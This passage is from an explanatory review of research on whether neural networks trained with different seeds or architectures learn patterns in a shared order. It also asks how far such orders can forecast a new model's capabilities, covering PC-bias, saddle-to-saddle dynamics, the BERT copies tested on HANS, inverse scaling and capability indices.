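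The correlations were higher, at 0.54 to 0.85, when the team measured nearness in the second-to-last layer of the trained network. But training moves pictures of the same class together in that layer, so a picture the network has learned well will have neighbours with the same label almost by construction. Spectral bias also doesn't explain how the network comes to arrange pictures this way.

A related proposal is that networks learn functions of increasing complexity. Nakkiran and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network's early performance is mostly what a linear classifier could achieve, and that the network keeps this ability as it learns more complex functions. This is consistent with ordinary networks first learning what linear networks learn. It doesn't explain why linear networks learn in the same order as each other, but the PC-bias does.

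Networks don't always go on to learn complex patterns after simple ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Across several architectures, scrambling the simple feature reduced trained networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling the complex ones left it perfect. Once the networks could classify correctly using the simple feature, little error remained to drive further learning. Networks that share a learning order may therefore stop before they learn some of the patterns they are capable of learning.

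### Averages before finer statistics

According to another account, networks first learn patterns that can be detected from low-order statistics, then patterns that require higher-order ones. The average value of each pixel in a class is a first-order statistic, and the way two pixels vary together is second-order. Third-order and higher statistics involve three or more pixels.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) tested whether networks learn simple statistics before complex ones by training them on artificial data that matched real data more and more closely. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real data as networks trained on real data. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real pictures and testing them on artificial ones that kept only the low-order statistics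 of each class.

The artificial CIFAR-10 pictures look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs to a person, yet the networks classified them well early in training. Accuracy peaked first on pictures that matched only first-order statistics, then peaked at a higher level on pictures that also matched second-order statistics. After each peak, accuracy fell, often below chance, as the networks began to rely on finer statistics.

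Belrose and colleagues also altered real pictures so that their averages and pairwise relations matched those of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, the convolutional network ConvNeXt assigned over 40% of the altered pictures to that other class, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Vision transformers showed a similar pattern, and network size made little difference.

Belrose and colleagues extended the account to text by proving that the frequencies of words and word sequences are the corresponding statistics. They tested Pythia models on random sequences that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of token pairs. Loss reached its early low point sooner on the single-token sequences than on the pair sequences, which is consistent with the n-gram phases in pretraining. The loss curves differed very little between seeds.

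Principal components come from second-order statistics, so the PC-bias describes the learning order within one stage of this sequence. Neither stage explains the order in which networks learn pictures that depend on higher-order statistics. The theoretical argument for the sequence is also informal. It is that when the loss is expanded into terms of increasing order, the lower terms should usually matter first.

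### Frequent skills first

The quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats a network's knowledge as a collection of separate skills, each either learned or not, and ranks them by how often the training data require them. If predicting one token in 100 requires one skill and predicting one in 10,000 requires another, the first million tokens contain about 10,000 examples of the first and 100 of the second. Two networks trained on similar text should therefore learn the skills in a similar order.

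The model also explains how loss can fall smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly. Suppose that the $k$-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, with $\alpha$ above 0. If every missing skill costs the same amount whenever the data call for it, the remaining loss after a network has learned the first $n$ skills is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

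This is a smooth curve, because each new skill removes only a small part of the loss.

A binary feature present in a share $p$ of examples has variance $p(1-p)$. A feature in one example out of ten therefore has about 90 times the variance of one in a thousand. If the two features vary independently, a linear network learns the common one about 90 times faster, so the PC-bias predicts the same learning order here as the quantization model.

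Frequency alone can't explain the learning order in image classifiers. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, and ordinary training shows each picture once per epoch. A frequency explanation would have to count how often the pictures' features recur, which requires knowing what those features are. The model also leaves out difficulty, but networks trained by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of short and long problems still succeed on the short ones first.

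### Learning one unit at a time

The newest of these accounts, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026), covers the widest range of architectures. It starts from the observation that loss often falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. It defines a simple solution as one that needs few units. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary layer, a filter in a convolutional layer, or an attention head in a transformer. Attention heads work in parallel, and each relates tokens to one another.

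The plateaus occur near saddles. At a saddle, the gradient is zero even though the loss could still fall in some directions, as at the top of a mountain pass. Training slows near a saddle because the gradient is small there. The theory's explanation of why networks pass from one saddle to the next has three parts.

The first part shows that the best solution of a small network is also a resting point of a larger one. If a network with one hidden neuron has reached its lowest possible loss, adding a second neuron whose weights are all zero doesn't change the output. The new neuron's incoming weights have no gradient because its outgoing weight is zero, and its outgoing weight has no gradient because the neuron outputs zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves the larger network's weights unchanged, even though a second neuron could reduce the loss. Under mild conditions, this resting point is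 a saddle.

The second part shows that a large network can keep behaving like a small one. Two neurons with identical weights get identical gradients, so they stay identical and together compute only what one neuron could. A neuron with zero weights stays at zero. A network with 100 neurons can therefore spend a long time computing a function that needs only two.

Real networks start with random weights, so their neurons are neither identical nor exactly zero. The third part explains why neurons can still come close to being identical or zero. If the weights start very small, some parts of the network grow much faster than others, for reasons that depend on the architecture.

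In a two-layer linear network, the data decide what grows first. Each pattern in the inputs goes together with a pattern in the correct outputs, with a strength $s_k$. Near the start, the weights for pattern $k$ grow in proportion to $e^{s_k t}$. If they start at a size of about $\epsilon$, then by the time the strongest pattern has reached a size of about 1, the second has reached only about

$$\epsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}.$$

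For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a second pattern half as strong as the first, this value is 0.03. The network reaches a plateau where it has learned the first pattern but almost nothing of the second. If the second pattern is 90% as strong as the first, the value is 0.5 and the stages overlap.

In linear self-attention, a simplified transformer layer, the starting weights decide which unit grows first. The simplest equation with the same behaviour is $\dot v = v^2$, where $\dot v$ is the speed at which a weight $v$ grows. After 49 units of time, a weight that starts at 0.02 reaches 1, while one that starts at 0.01 reaches only about 0.02. The first weight goes from twice as large as the second to about fifty times as large.

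Zhang and colleagues checked three consequences in simulations:

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Equally strong patterns | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but several remain |
| Larger random starting weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

Linear self-attention learns faster with more units because, among many random starting weights, the largest few are closer in size. This shortens the delay before the next unit learns.

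Every seed gives the same ranking when the data determine how fast the network learns each pattern. When the starting weights determine this instead, which unit grows first and how long the plateaus last depend on the seed. Separate runs could still learn the same patterns in the same order, because the same data drive the growth, but the theory gives less reason to expect them to learn each pattern at the same time.

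The analysis of growth covers only two-layer networks. Many deeper networks also learned in stages in the simulations, but Zhang and colleagues only conjecture which mechanism operates in each layer. For the first step in deep networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved a result in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. Along the best route away from the starting saddle, the strongest pattern in the weights of layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as strong as any other, so at least twice as strong in layer 16.

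Not all networks learn in stages. Those with large random starting weights generally don't. Networks whose neurons use the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, probably don't either, because neurons whose weights are proportional to each other don't stay that way during training. A linear network with a single output can reach its best solution with one unit, so it has no further stages.

### Labels and starting weights

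The PC-bias and the saddle-to-saddle theory differ on which property of the data determines how fast a network learns a pattern. In the PC-bias, the speed depends on how much the inputs vary, which is independent of the labels. In the linear case of the saddle-to-saddle theory, it depends on how strongly the inputs and labels are related.

Suppose a network must decide whether a photograph was taken indoors and whether it shows a cat. Brightness varies a lot ($d = 10$) but is only moderately related to whether the photograph was taken indoors (strength 0.5). Ear shape varies less ($d = 1$) but is closely related to whether it shows a cat (strength 0.9). The PC-bias predicts that the network learns to use brightness first, while the saddle-to-saddle theory predicts that it starts with ear shape.

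The two rankings can both be right because they assume different starting weights. Hacohen and Weinshall start with wide layers and weights of ordinary size, so the other layers pass the gradient on almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues start with weights close to zero, where the surrounding layers limit how fast each layer can grow. The two rankings may often coincide in natural photographs, since the largest principal components tend to be related to the class.

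Whitening could help distinguish between the two theories because it makes the inputs vary equally in every direction but leaves some patterns more strongly related to the labels than others. Saxe and colleagues assumed whitened inputs and still found that two-layer linear networks learn in stages. The order that remains in whitened VGG-19 networks could have a similar cause, but those networks are deep and non-linear, so neither theory applies to them directly. Training VGG-19 on whitened images from both ordinary and very small starting weights would help to settle this. If the patterns' relation to the labels causes the shared order, more of that order should remain after whitening when the weights start small.

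## When networks with similar training behave differently

Networks can learn familiar examples in the same order and still respond differently to inputs unlike those they trained on. Path dependence is the degree to which a trained model's behaviour depends on chance details of its training run, such as the seed or the order of the batches. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) lists reasons to expect high path dependence and reasons to expect low path dependence.

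A feature that a network learns early can remove the error that would have driven it to learn an alternative. The same task may also have several stable representations. And some abilities need a chain of parts that are useless on their own, so a network may assemble them in one run and not in another.

However, a late reorganisation could erase what the network learned early. Something like this happens in grokking, where a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training set. One solution might also be so much better than the rest that every run reaches it, or low-loss paths might connect solutions that look different.

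Hebbar and Hubinger took no side on whether machine learning is path dependent. They distinguished how well the middle of a training run predicts its end from how well one run predicts another, and left open whether the two are correlated. Shared learning order is evidence about how well one run predicts another, but only for the tests on which researchers measured it. One reader replied that path dependence probably varies between training processes, so it makes little sense to ask whether machine learning as a whole has it. Later experiments fit that view and show that path dependence also varies with the test.

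### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a 2018 transformer pretrained to fill in missing words in text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of it on a dataset called MNLI to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

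The 100 copies behaved nearly identically on MNLI's standard test. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on another 526.

The team then used HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. This fails when the first sentence is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer visited the doctor". Random guessing on HANS gives 50% accuracy.

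| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, word overlap, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, word overlap, shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% | 19% |
| – of these, passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The copies differed widely on some of the cases where the shortcut fails, but they all failed on passives. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that the network is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where it ends up. A 2022 result by Juneja and colleagues, summarised in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), gives some support for this. The copies that did well on the word-overlap cases and the copies that failed them lay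 in separate basins, with higher loss between them.

### How far the fine-tuning reply goes

Choshen and colleagues note briefly that these results differ from their own, but that the setup also differs because it involves fine-tuning.

General instability in fine-tuning is unlikely to explain why McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT differed so much on the difficult word-overlap cases. They used the base model, and its scores on those cases had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another sentence-pair task and estimated how much their true accuracy varied, leaving out the noise from a finite test set. The standard deviation was 2.08 points for the large model but only 0.21 for the base model. The comparison is inexact because the tasks differ. The copies also shared pretrained weights, which should have made them more alike,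 and McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if each copy had its own pretraining.

The reply also leaves out a difference in measurement: the correlations that Choshen and colleagues report don't depend on how well each model does overall. Based on the published means and standard deviations for the 30 HANS subcategories, the scores of two typical BERT copies would correlate at about 0.97 across all 30, and at roughly 0.7 across the 15 on which the shortcuts fail. Largely the same subcategories are harder for both copies, even though the copies differ in how many examples they get right. The two findings are therefore compatible, with or without fine-tuning.

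### Fifty pretraining runs

Differences between seeds also appear in pretraining. In the fifty Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, most measures began to improve around step 1,000, regardless of seed or model size. The team also compared how models of the same size answered multiple-choice science questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak may only mean that all the models began with the same wrong answers. The later value is midway between chance and complete agreement, even though accuracy was similar across seeds.

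Two of the fifty runs were outliers, with final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had 410 million parameters, the largest size in the study, and they were the only runs with spikes in their loss. The team summarised the weights at each checkpoint with a set of statistics and used an algorithm to sort the checkpoints into five states. The other runs passed through these states in sequence, but the outliers left the sequence long before their test scores fell and returned to earlier states.

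The number of checkpoints a run spent in each state almost perfectly reproduced the final accuracy of the ten largest models ($R^2 = 0.99$). The two outliers probably explain most of this close fit, since the same method explained almost none of the variation in accuracy at 160 million parameters ($R^2 = 0.03$), where there were no outliers. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to be reliable, which is too late to save much computing time. Even without the outliers, the largest models changed state at less consistent times than the smaller ones, so much larger models may not be as stable as small ones.

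### Training data that fit two rules

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit every question in the training data, but only one of them is correct English:

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary verb | Move the main auxiliary verb |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
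| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The training questions were all like the first row, and the final test used sentences like the second. A model that moves the first auxiliary scores 0% on that test, and one that moves the main auxiliary scores 100%. Every model scored 100% on new questions like those in training.

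The models also practised repeating statements word for word, which let the team add evidence about sentence structure without giving away the rule for questions. When these statements contained no clause between subject and verb, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule. When all of them did, most seeds learned it. With a mixture, some seeds settled on one rule, some on the other, and some kept switching. The study measures this switching by the average change in accuracy between successive checkpoints:

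$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left|\mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

Here $T$ is the set of checkpoints, 2,000 steps apart, and $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ is accuracy on the final test. A run that stays at 0% or 100% has a value of 0, while one that alternates between 30% and 70% has a value of 0.4. All the stable runs ended at 0% or 100%. The unstable runs ended at many values in between, so the two groups are clear only without them.

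The number of distinct sentence structures in the repeated statements also mattered. With fewer than five, the models memorised the structures and didn't learn a general rule. With between five and 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, the models reliably learned the correct rule.

These sentences are artificial, with a vocabulary of 72 words, but comparing them with ordinary text is useful. The Pythia models that Michaelov and Arnett tested soon stopped relying on the nearest-noun shortcut, which fails on many sentences in ordinary text. Qin and colleagues removed sentences of that kind from a similar task, on verb agreement, and again found that networks trained with different seeds could learn different rules.

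### A capability in some seeds but not others

Networks trained from different random seeds can also differ in whether they acquire a capability at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

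This can make a capability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If a share $p$ of runs succeeds, average accuracy is

$$\bar a = p\,\mu_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{failure}},$$

where each $\mu$ is the average accuracy of that group. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 0%:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average accuracy | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
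| Smallest | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 72% | 90% |

Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump from 0% to 90%, although the chance of success rises steadily with size. The groups in the real experiment remained when the team measured loss instead of scoring answers as right or wrong, so the scoring method didn't create them.

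For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer. They then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near 0% because they didn't answer in multiple-choice format. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or higher. A model three times as large consistently reached that level with only 10% exam questions.

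The copies therefore differed mainly in answer format rather than in knowledge. Resetting two parts of a finished model also only approximates separate pretraining. But the distribution of training loss over the whole mixture had a single smooth peak across the 80 copies, so it did not reveal the split.

If a model never acquires a capability when trained with one seed, that capability comes last in that run's learning order, but it may fall in the middle when the same model is trained with another seed. Liu and colleagues compared single runs of different models, so we can't tell from their correlations how much of the disagreement between models comes from the seed.

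### Items on which better models do worse

Sometimes networks change in the same direction, but for the worse. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) plots a network's chance of classifying one picture correctly against its accuracy on the whole test set. The curve rises for many pictures, but for some it falls over part of its range. One photograph of corn cobs looks like a honeycomb at low resolution. Weak networks classify it as a honeycomb, while somewhat better ones assign that label a low probability but do not yet assign a high one to corn.

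To rule out wrong labels as the cause, the team collected 1,000 pictures on which ResNet-18 tended to get worse, keeping only those that a separate, pretrained model classified correctly. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these pictures fell by about 20 points. The same happened with DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to choose the pictures, so selection alone doesn't explain the decline. The pictures break the nested pattern, in which a better network keeps what a weaker one gets right, but the two architectures still behaved alike. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, however, improved on the same pictures.

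Similar exceptions occur in language models, including on some of the grammar tests where accuracy falls during training. On some tasks, models do worse as they get larger or train for longer, which is called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a contest to find such tasks and chose 11 winners from 99 submissions (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). In one task, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Larger models corrected the mistake more often, probably because they had learned more strongly which words to expect. Other tasks redefine a familiar symbol or give worked examples that suggest the wrong method. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) cites another case, the TruthfulQA benchmark, on which larger models were more likely to predict popular misconceptions.

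Many of these trends did not continue in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with up to five times as much computing power as the largest models in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On some of the others, accuracy fell and then recovered, which they attribute to an easier, misleading task that only sufficiently large models can ignore. GPT-4, released in 2023, still corrected the spelling in at least one example of the repetition task. PaLM and GPT-4 are several generations old, so these results are poor evidence about how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

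*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling within ordinary benchmarks. Models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 problems. On those 115, the small models averaged 66.1% and the large ones 41.5%. The study selected these problems because the small models did better on them, which exaggerates the gap. Testing models that weren't used in the selection on the same problems would show how much of the gap is real.

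### Signs that separate runs may diverge

The HANS, question and addition experiments all support the idea that runs diverge when the training examples fit more than one rule. The question experiment is the strongest evidence, because changing the training sentences changed whether the seeds agreed. This explanation doesn't cover every case. The outlier Pythia runs had unstable training, and the Qwen copies split when exam questions were scarce, even though answering in the right format would have reduced their loss. In inverse scaling, models often move together towards the wrong answer.

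Before relying on a shared order, one can check for several warning signs:

- A simple shortcut gives the right answer on nearly all the training examples. To find out, write down the intended rule and a plausible shortcut, then count the examples on which they disagree.
- Accuracy is far below chance on new examples where the two rules disagree. A score of 5% on a two-choice test suggests that the model is following the wrong rule.
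- Accuracy on those examples swings between checkpoints while accuracy on the standard test stays steady.
- Different seeds form separate groups, which an average over seeds would hide.
- The loss spikes during training, or accuracy on an item falls as the model improves overall.

A few seeds may not be enough to reveal separate groups. If 20% of runs follow the less common rule, a set of five runs will include none of them about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). It takes 14 runs to bring that risk below 5%.

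## Predicting a model's behaviour from the order other models followed

If models learn in a shared order, we should be able to estimate what a new model can already do from how far it has progressed. Choshen and colleagues argue that one neural language model can be used to predict the order in which another will learn grammatical phenomena, if the two have similar average accuracy. They support this with correlations, which are unaffected by differences in level, whereas a forecast must give a number for each phenomenon.

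### From a reference model to a forecast

1. Choose a reference model with saved checkpoints, and test every checkpoint on the phenomena of interest.
2. Measure the new model's overall performance and find the reference checkpoint that matches it.
3. Take the reference model's accuracy on each phenomenon at that checkpoint as the forecast.
4. Test the new model with the same questions, and compare the forecast's errors with those of a baseline that assigns every phenomenon the new model's average.

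The numbers in this example are invented. The new model averages 70%, so the matching checkpoint is the one where the reference model also averages 70%.

| Phenomenon | Reference, earlier checkpoint | Reference, matching checkpoint (forecast) | New model | Forecast error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | 80% | 95% | 93% | 2 | 23 |
| Irregular verb forms | 75% | 88% | 85% | 3 | 15 |
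| Subject–verb agreement | 65% | 80% | 76% | 4 | 6 |
| Reflexives | 55% | 65% | 62% | 3 | 8 |
| "Ever" in questions | 45% | 52% | 72% | 20 | 2 |
| Quantifiers | 40% | 40% | 32% | 8 | 38 |
| Average | 60% | 70% | 70% | 6.7 | 15.3 |

The forecast's average error is less than half the baseline's, but it is wrong about "ever" by 20 points, perhaps because the new model trained on text with many more questions of this kind. The forecast and actual scores both average 70%, so if the new model does 20 points better than forecast on "ever", it must do a total of 20 points worse on the other five phenomena.

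The flat baseline is easy to beat, because any model scores lower on some phenomena than on others. A stricter baseline adds 10 points to every score from the reference model's earlier checkpoint, which averages 60%. Its average error is 7.0 points, barely worse than the forecast's 6.7. Matching the stage of training therefore adds very little in this example, and almost all of the forecast's success comes from information about which phenomena are hard.

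The forecast would be circular if it required testing the new model on all six phenomena to find its average, because those tests would reveal the results it is meant to predict. The new model therefore has to be matched to another model in some other way, such as by its score on a small sample of the questions or its loss on unseen text. Loss works best when both models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that pretraining loss then corresponds to capability, even across different sizes, architectures and ways of splitting text into tokens.

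### What an order can and cannot supply

A learning order can indicate which abilities a model will learn first and which examples a stronger model will add. Hacohen and colleagues found that ResNet-50 learned what AlexNet had learned before adding more, so it is safe to predict that ResNet-50 will learn the pictures AlexNet learns. But AlexNet's order gives little guidance about the pictures it never learns, because it ranks them all equally last.

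A reference model must be at least as advanced as the model whose behaviour it is meant to predict. No such reference exists for the strongest model of its time, so forecasting that model's new abilities means extrapolating beyond any order researchers have observed.

Knowing the order in which models learn abilities is also not enough to predict when a new model will learn each one. That requires a separate forecast of overall progress, such as a scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and amount of training data). Small errors in that forecast can shift the predicted time considerably. Suppose the reference model learned arithmetic when its loss reached 2.00, and the new model's loss falls by only 0.01 per 20 billion tokens around that point. If the scaling law's loss prediction is off by 0.02, the predicted time is off by 40 billion tokens.

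An order also cannot predict behaviour on tests that nobody gave the reference model. Models that agree on familiar tests can behave differently on others, as the copies of BERT did.

Liu and colleagues suggest using a shared order to monitor pretraining by checking whether abilities develop ahead of or behind schedule. This doesn't require a perfect forecast. If a model lags on one skill but matches a reference model on the rest, engineers have a specific reason to examine its training data.

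An order that predicts how models learn doesn't necessarily improve training when used as a curriculum. Hacohen and colleagues found no apparent benefit from ordering examples this way, using a 2019 method by Hacohen and Weinshall that can turn any ranking of examples into a curriculum. One possible reason is that ordinary training already follows this order. For language models, Elgaar and Amiri describe the evidence on curricula in general as mixed. Some studies report gains for the same amount of computing, while others find little or no effect in large models.

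### Predicting one task from the others

Liu and colleagues tried to reconstruct a model's learning curve on one composite task, such as translating "bonjour" into "HELLO", from the same model's curves on other tasks.

They first represented each task by a function vector, a list of numbers that summarises the model's internal activity while it does the task. To compute one, they gave the model prompts with solved examples, recorded its activity just before it began to answer, and averaged the recordings from the prompts it answered correctly. They used the full activity at one layer for eight of the nine models and the output of selected attention heads for OLMo-2 13B.

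They then used kernel regression, which predicts an unknown value from known ones and relies on similarity to decide how much each should count. The similarity between tasks $i$ and $j$, with vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$, is

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

It is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The predicted accuracy on the held-out task $c$ at training step $t$ is a weighted sum of the accuracies $a_i(t)$ on the other tasks at the same step:

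$$\hat a_c(t) = \sum_i w_i\, a_i(t), \qquad w = (K+\lambda I)^{-1} k_c.$$

Here $k_c$ lists the similarities between the held-out task and the others, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the small number $\lambda$ keeps the weights from becoming extreme. Suppose only two tasks matter, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the model scores 50% and 80% on them at some step, the prediction for the held-out task is 62%. The weights stay the same throughout the run.

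Liu and colleagues repeated this for 26 composite tasks. They left out tasks whose accuracy hardly changed, mostly those that involve spelling words backwards. The table gives the results for four models and the average over all nine, with errors in percentage points:

| Model | All other tasks: $R^2$ | All other tasks: error | Simple tasks only: $R^2$ | Simple tasks only: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
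| Pythia-410M | 0.68 | 19.5 | 0.72 | 30.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.77 | 6.8 | 0.69 | 20.8 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.69 | 7.9 | 0.49 | 21.5 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.84 | 9.9 | 0.86 | 24.2 |
| Average of nine models | 0.75 | 10.5 | 0.69 | 24.0 |

Across the nine models, $R^2$ ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 when the method could use all other tasks. When it could use only simple tasks, the average error more than doubled, although $R^2$ fell only slightly for most models and rose for two.

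The two measures can diverge because $R^2$ here is the square of Pearson's correlation, which ignores level and scale. If the true accuracies are 20%, 40% and 80% and the predictions are 10%, 20% and 40%, $R^2$ is 1 but the average error is 23 points. Any two steadily rising curves also correlate, whatever the tasks. The reported results compare only the two sets of tasks, so they don't show how much the method improves on using the average curve of all the other tasks.

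Liu and colleagues conclude that composite tasks have something in common that their simple parts don't capture. Near-duplicate tasks could also explain part of the difference. Turning "bonjour" into "HELLO" is very similar to turning "hola" into "HELLO", and the method can use that similarity only when it has access to composites. For OLMo-2 7B, the prediction for the French task had an $R^2$ of 0.99 and an error of 1.7 points. But a near-duplicate doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. Translating English into uppercase French has an equally close counterpart in Spanish, yet its $R^2$ was only 0.51.

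The paper doesn't specify which checkpoint the vectors come from. The formula uses one vector per task for the entire run, and the vectors come only from correct answers, so someone must have tested the model on the held-out task at a checkpoint where it could already do at least some of the prompts. The prediction for each step also requires the same model's accuracy on the other tasks at that step.

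The method therefore fills in missing results from a run that researchers have already observed, and does not forecast a future run. With it, researchers might not need to test every task at every checkpoint. To test whether it can forecast, they could use the vectors and curves from a finished Pythia run to predict the curves of an OLMo model, matching the two models by overall performance.

### A few dimensions behind many scores

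Forecasting from a single average works best if models differ mainly in how far they have progressed, as the one-dimension account of grammar learning holds. Comparing finished models tests this idea more broadly. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 pretrained models from 21 families. One principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three explained about 97%. The first was close to a weighted average of all the benchmark scores, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming.

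A first component that explains 80% of the variance can still leave large errors. If a typical benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, and the components fit every benchmark equally well, the first component alone leaves errors of about 9 points and the first three leave about 3.5. The share also depends on how much the models differ in general strength. In a group whose general strength varied half as much but whose other differences were the same, the first component's variance would fall to a quarter and its share would drop from 80% to 50%.

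Within a model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (the number of calculations used in training). Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues extrapolated from these relations and report that they could predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require a series of actions, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

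Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, modelled 12 benchmarks with a few hidden skills. Their formula for the level of skill $k$ in family $i$ uses the model's size $s$ and its number of training tokens $t$:

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{ik} + \beta_{k1}\log s + \beta_{k2}\log t + \beta_{k3}\log s\,\log t.$$

Only $\alpha_{ik}$, which stands for the family's efficiency, differs between families, so the method usually needs scores from at least one model in a family, often the smallest, to predict the others. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that treated every benchmark separately.

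In the three-skill version, the team named the skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, while knowledge depended strongly on both size and the number of training tokens. Two models with the same average score can therefore have different strengths if one is large and trained on few tokens and the other is small and trained on many. This is a reason to choose a reference model with a ratio of tokens to parameters similar to the target model's, or to match models on several skills instead of one average.

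The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, relies on a single dimension. It started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach behind it, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces it to item response theory, which was developed to compare students who took different exams. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

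$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the steepness of the curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on the scale and GPT-5 (at medium effort) is at 150.

The formula gives two models with the same capability value the same expected score on every benchmark, so the index assumes a shared profile instead of testing for one. Even with a single capability dimension, the ranking of benchmarks by score can change as capability increases. For example, if one benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, and another has a difficulty of 155 and a steepness of 0.05, a model at 140 scores 12% on the first and 32% on the second, but a model at 160 scores 88% and 56%.

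*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four skills. It argues that a single scale fails when it covers people as well as models, because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. It also cites an Epoch AI analysis in which differences among models alone pointed to more than one dimension.

### Tasks that do not improve smoothly

Scores on individual tasks are much less predictable than these summaries suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related accuracy to loss. Accuracy improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula closely on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, accuracy fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

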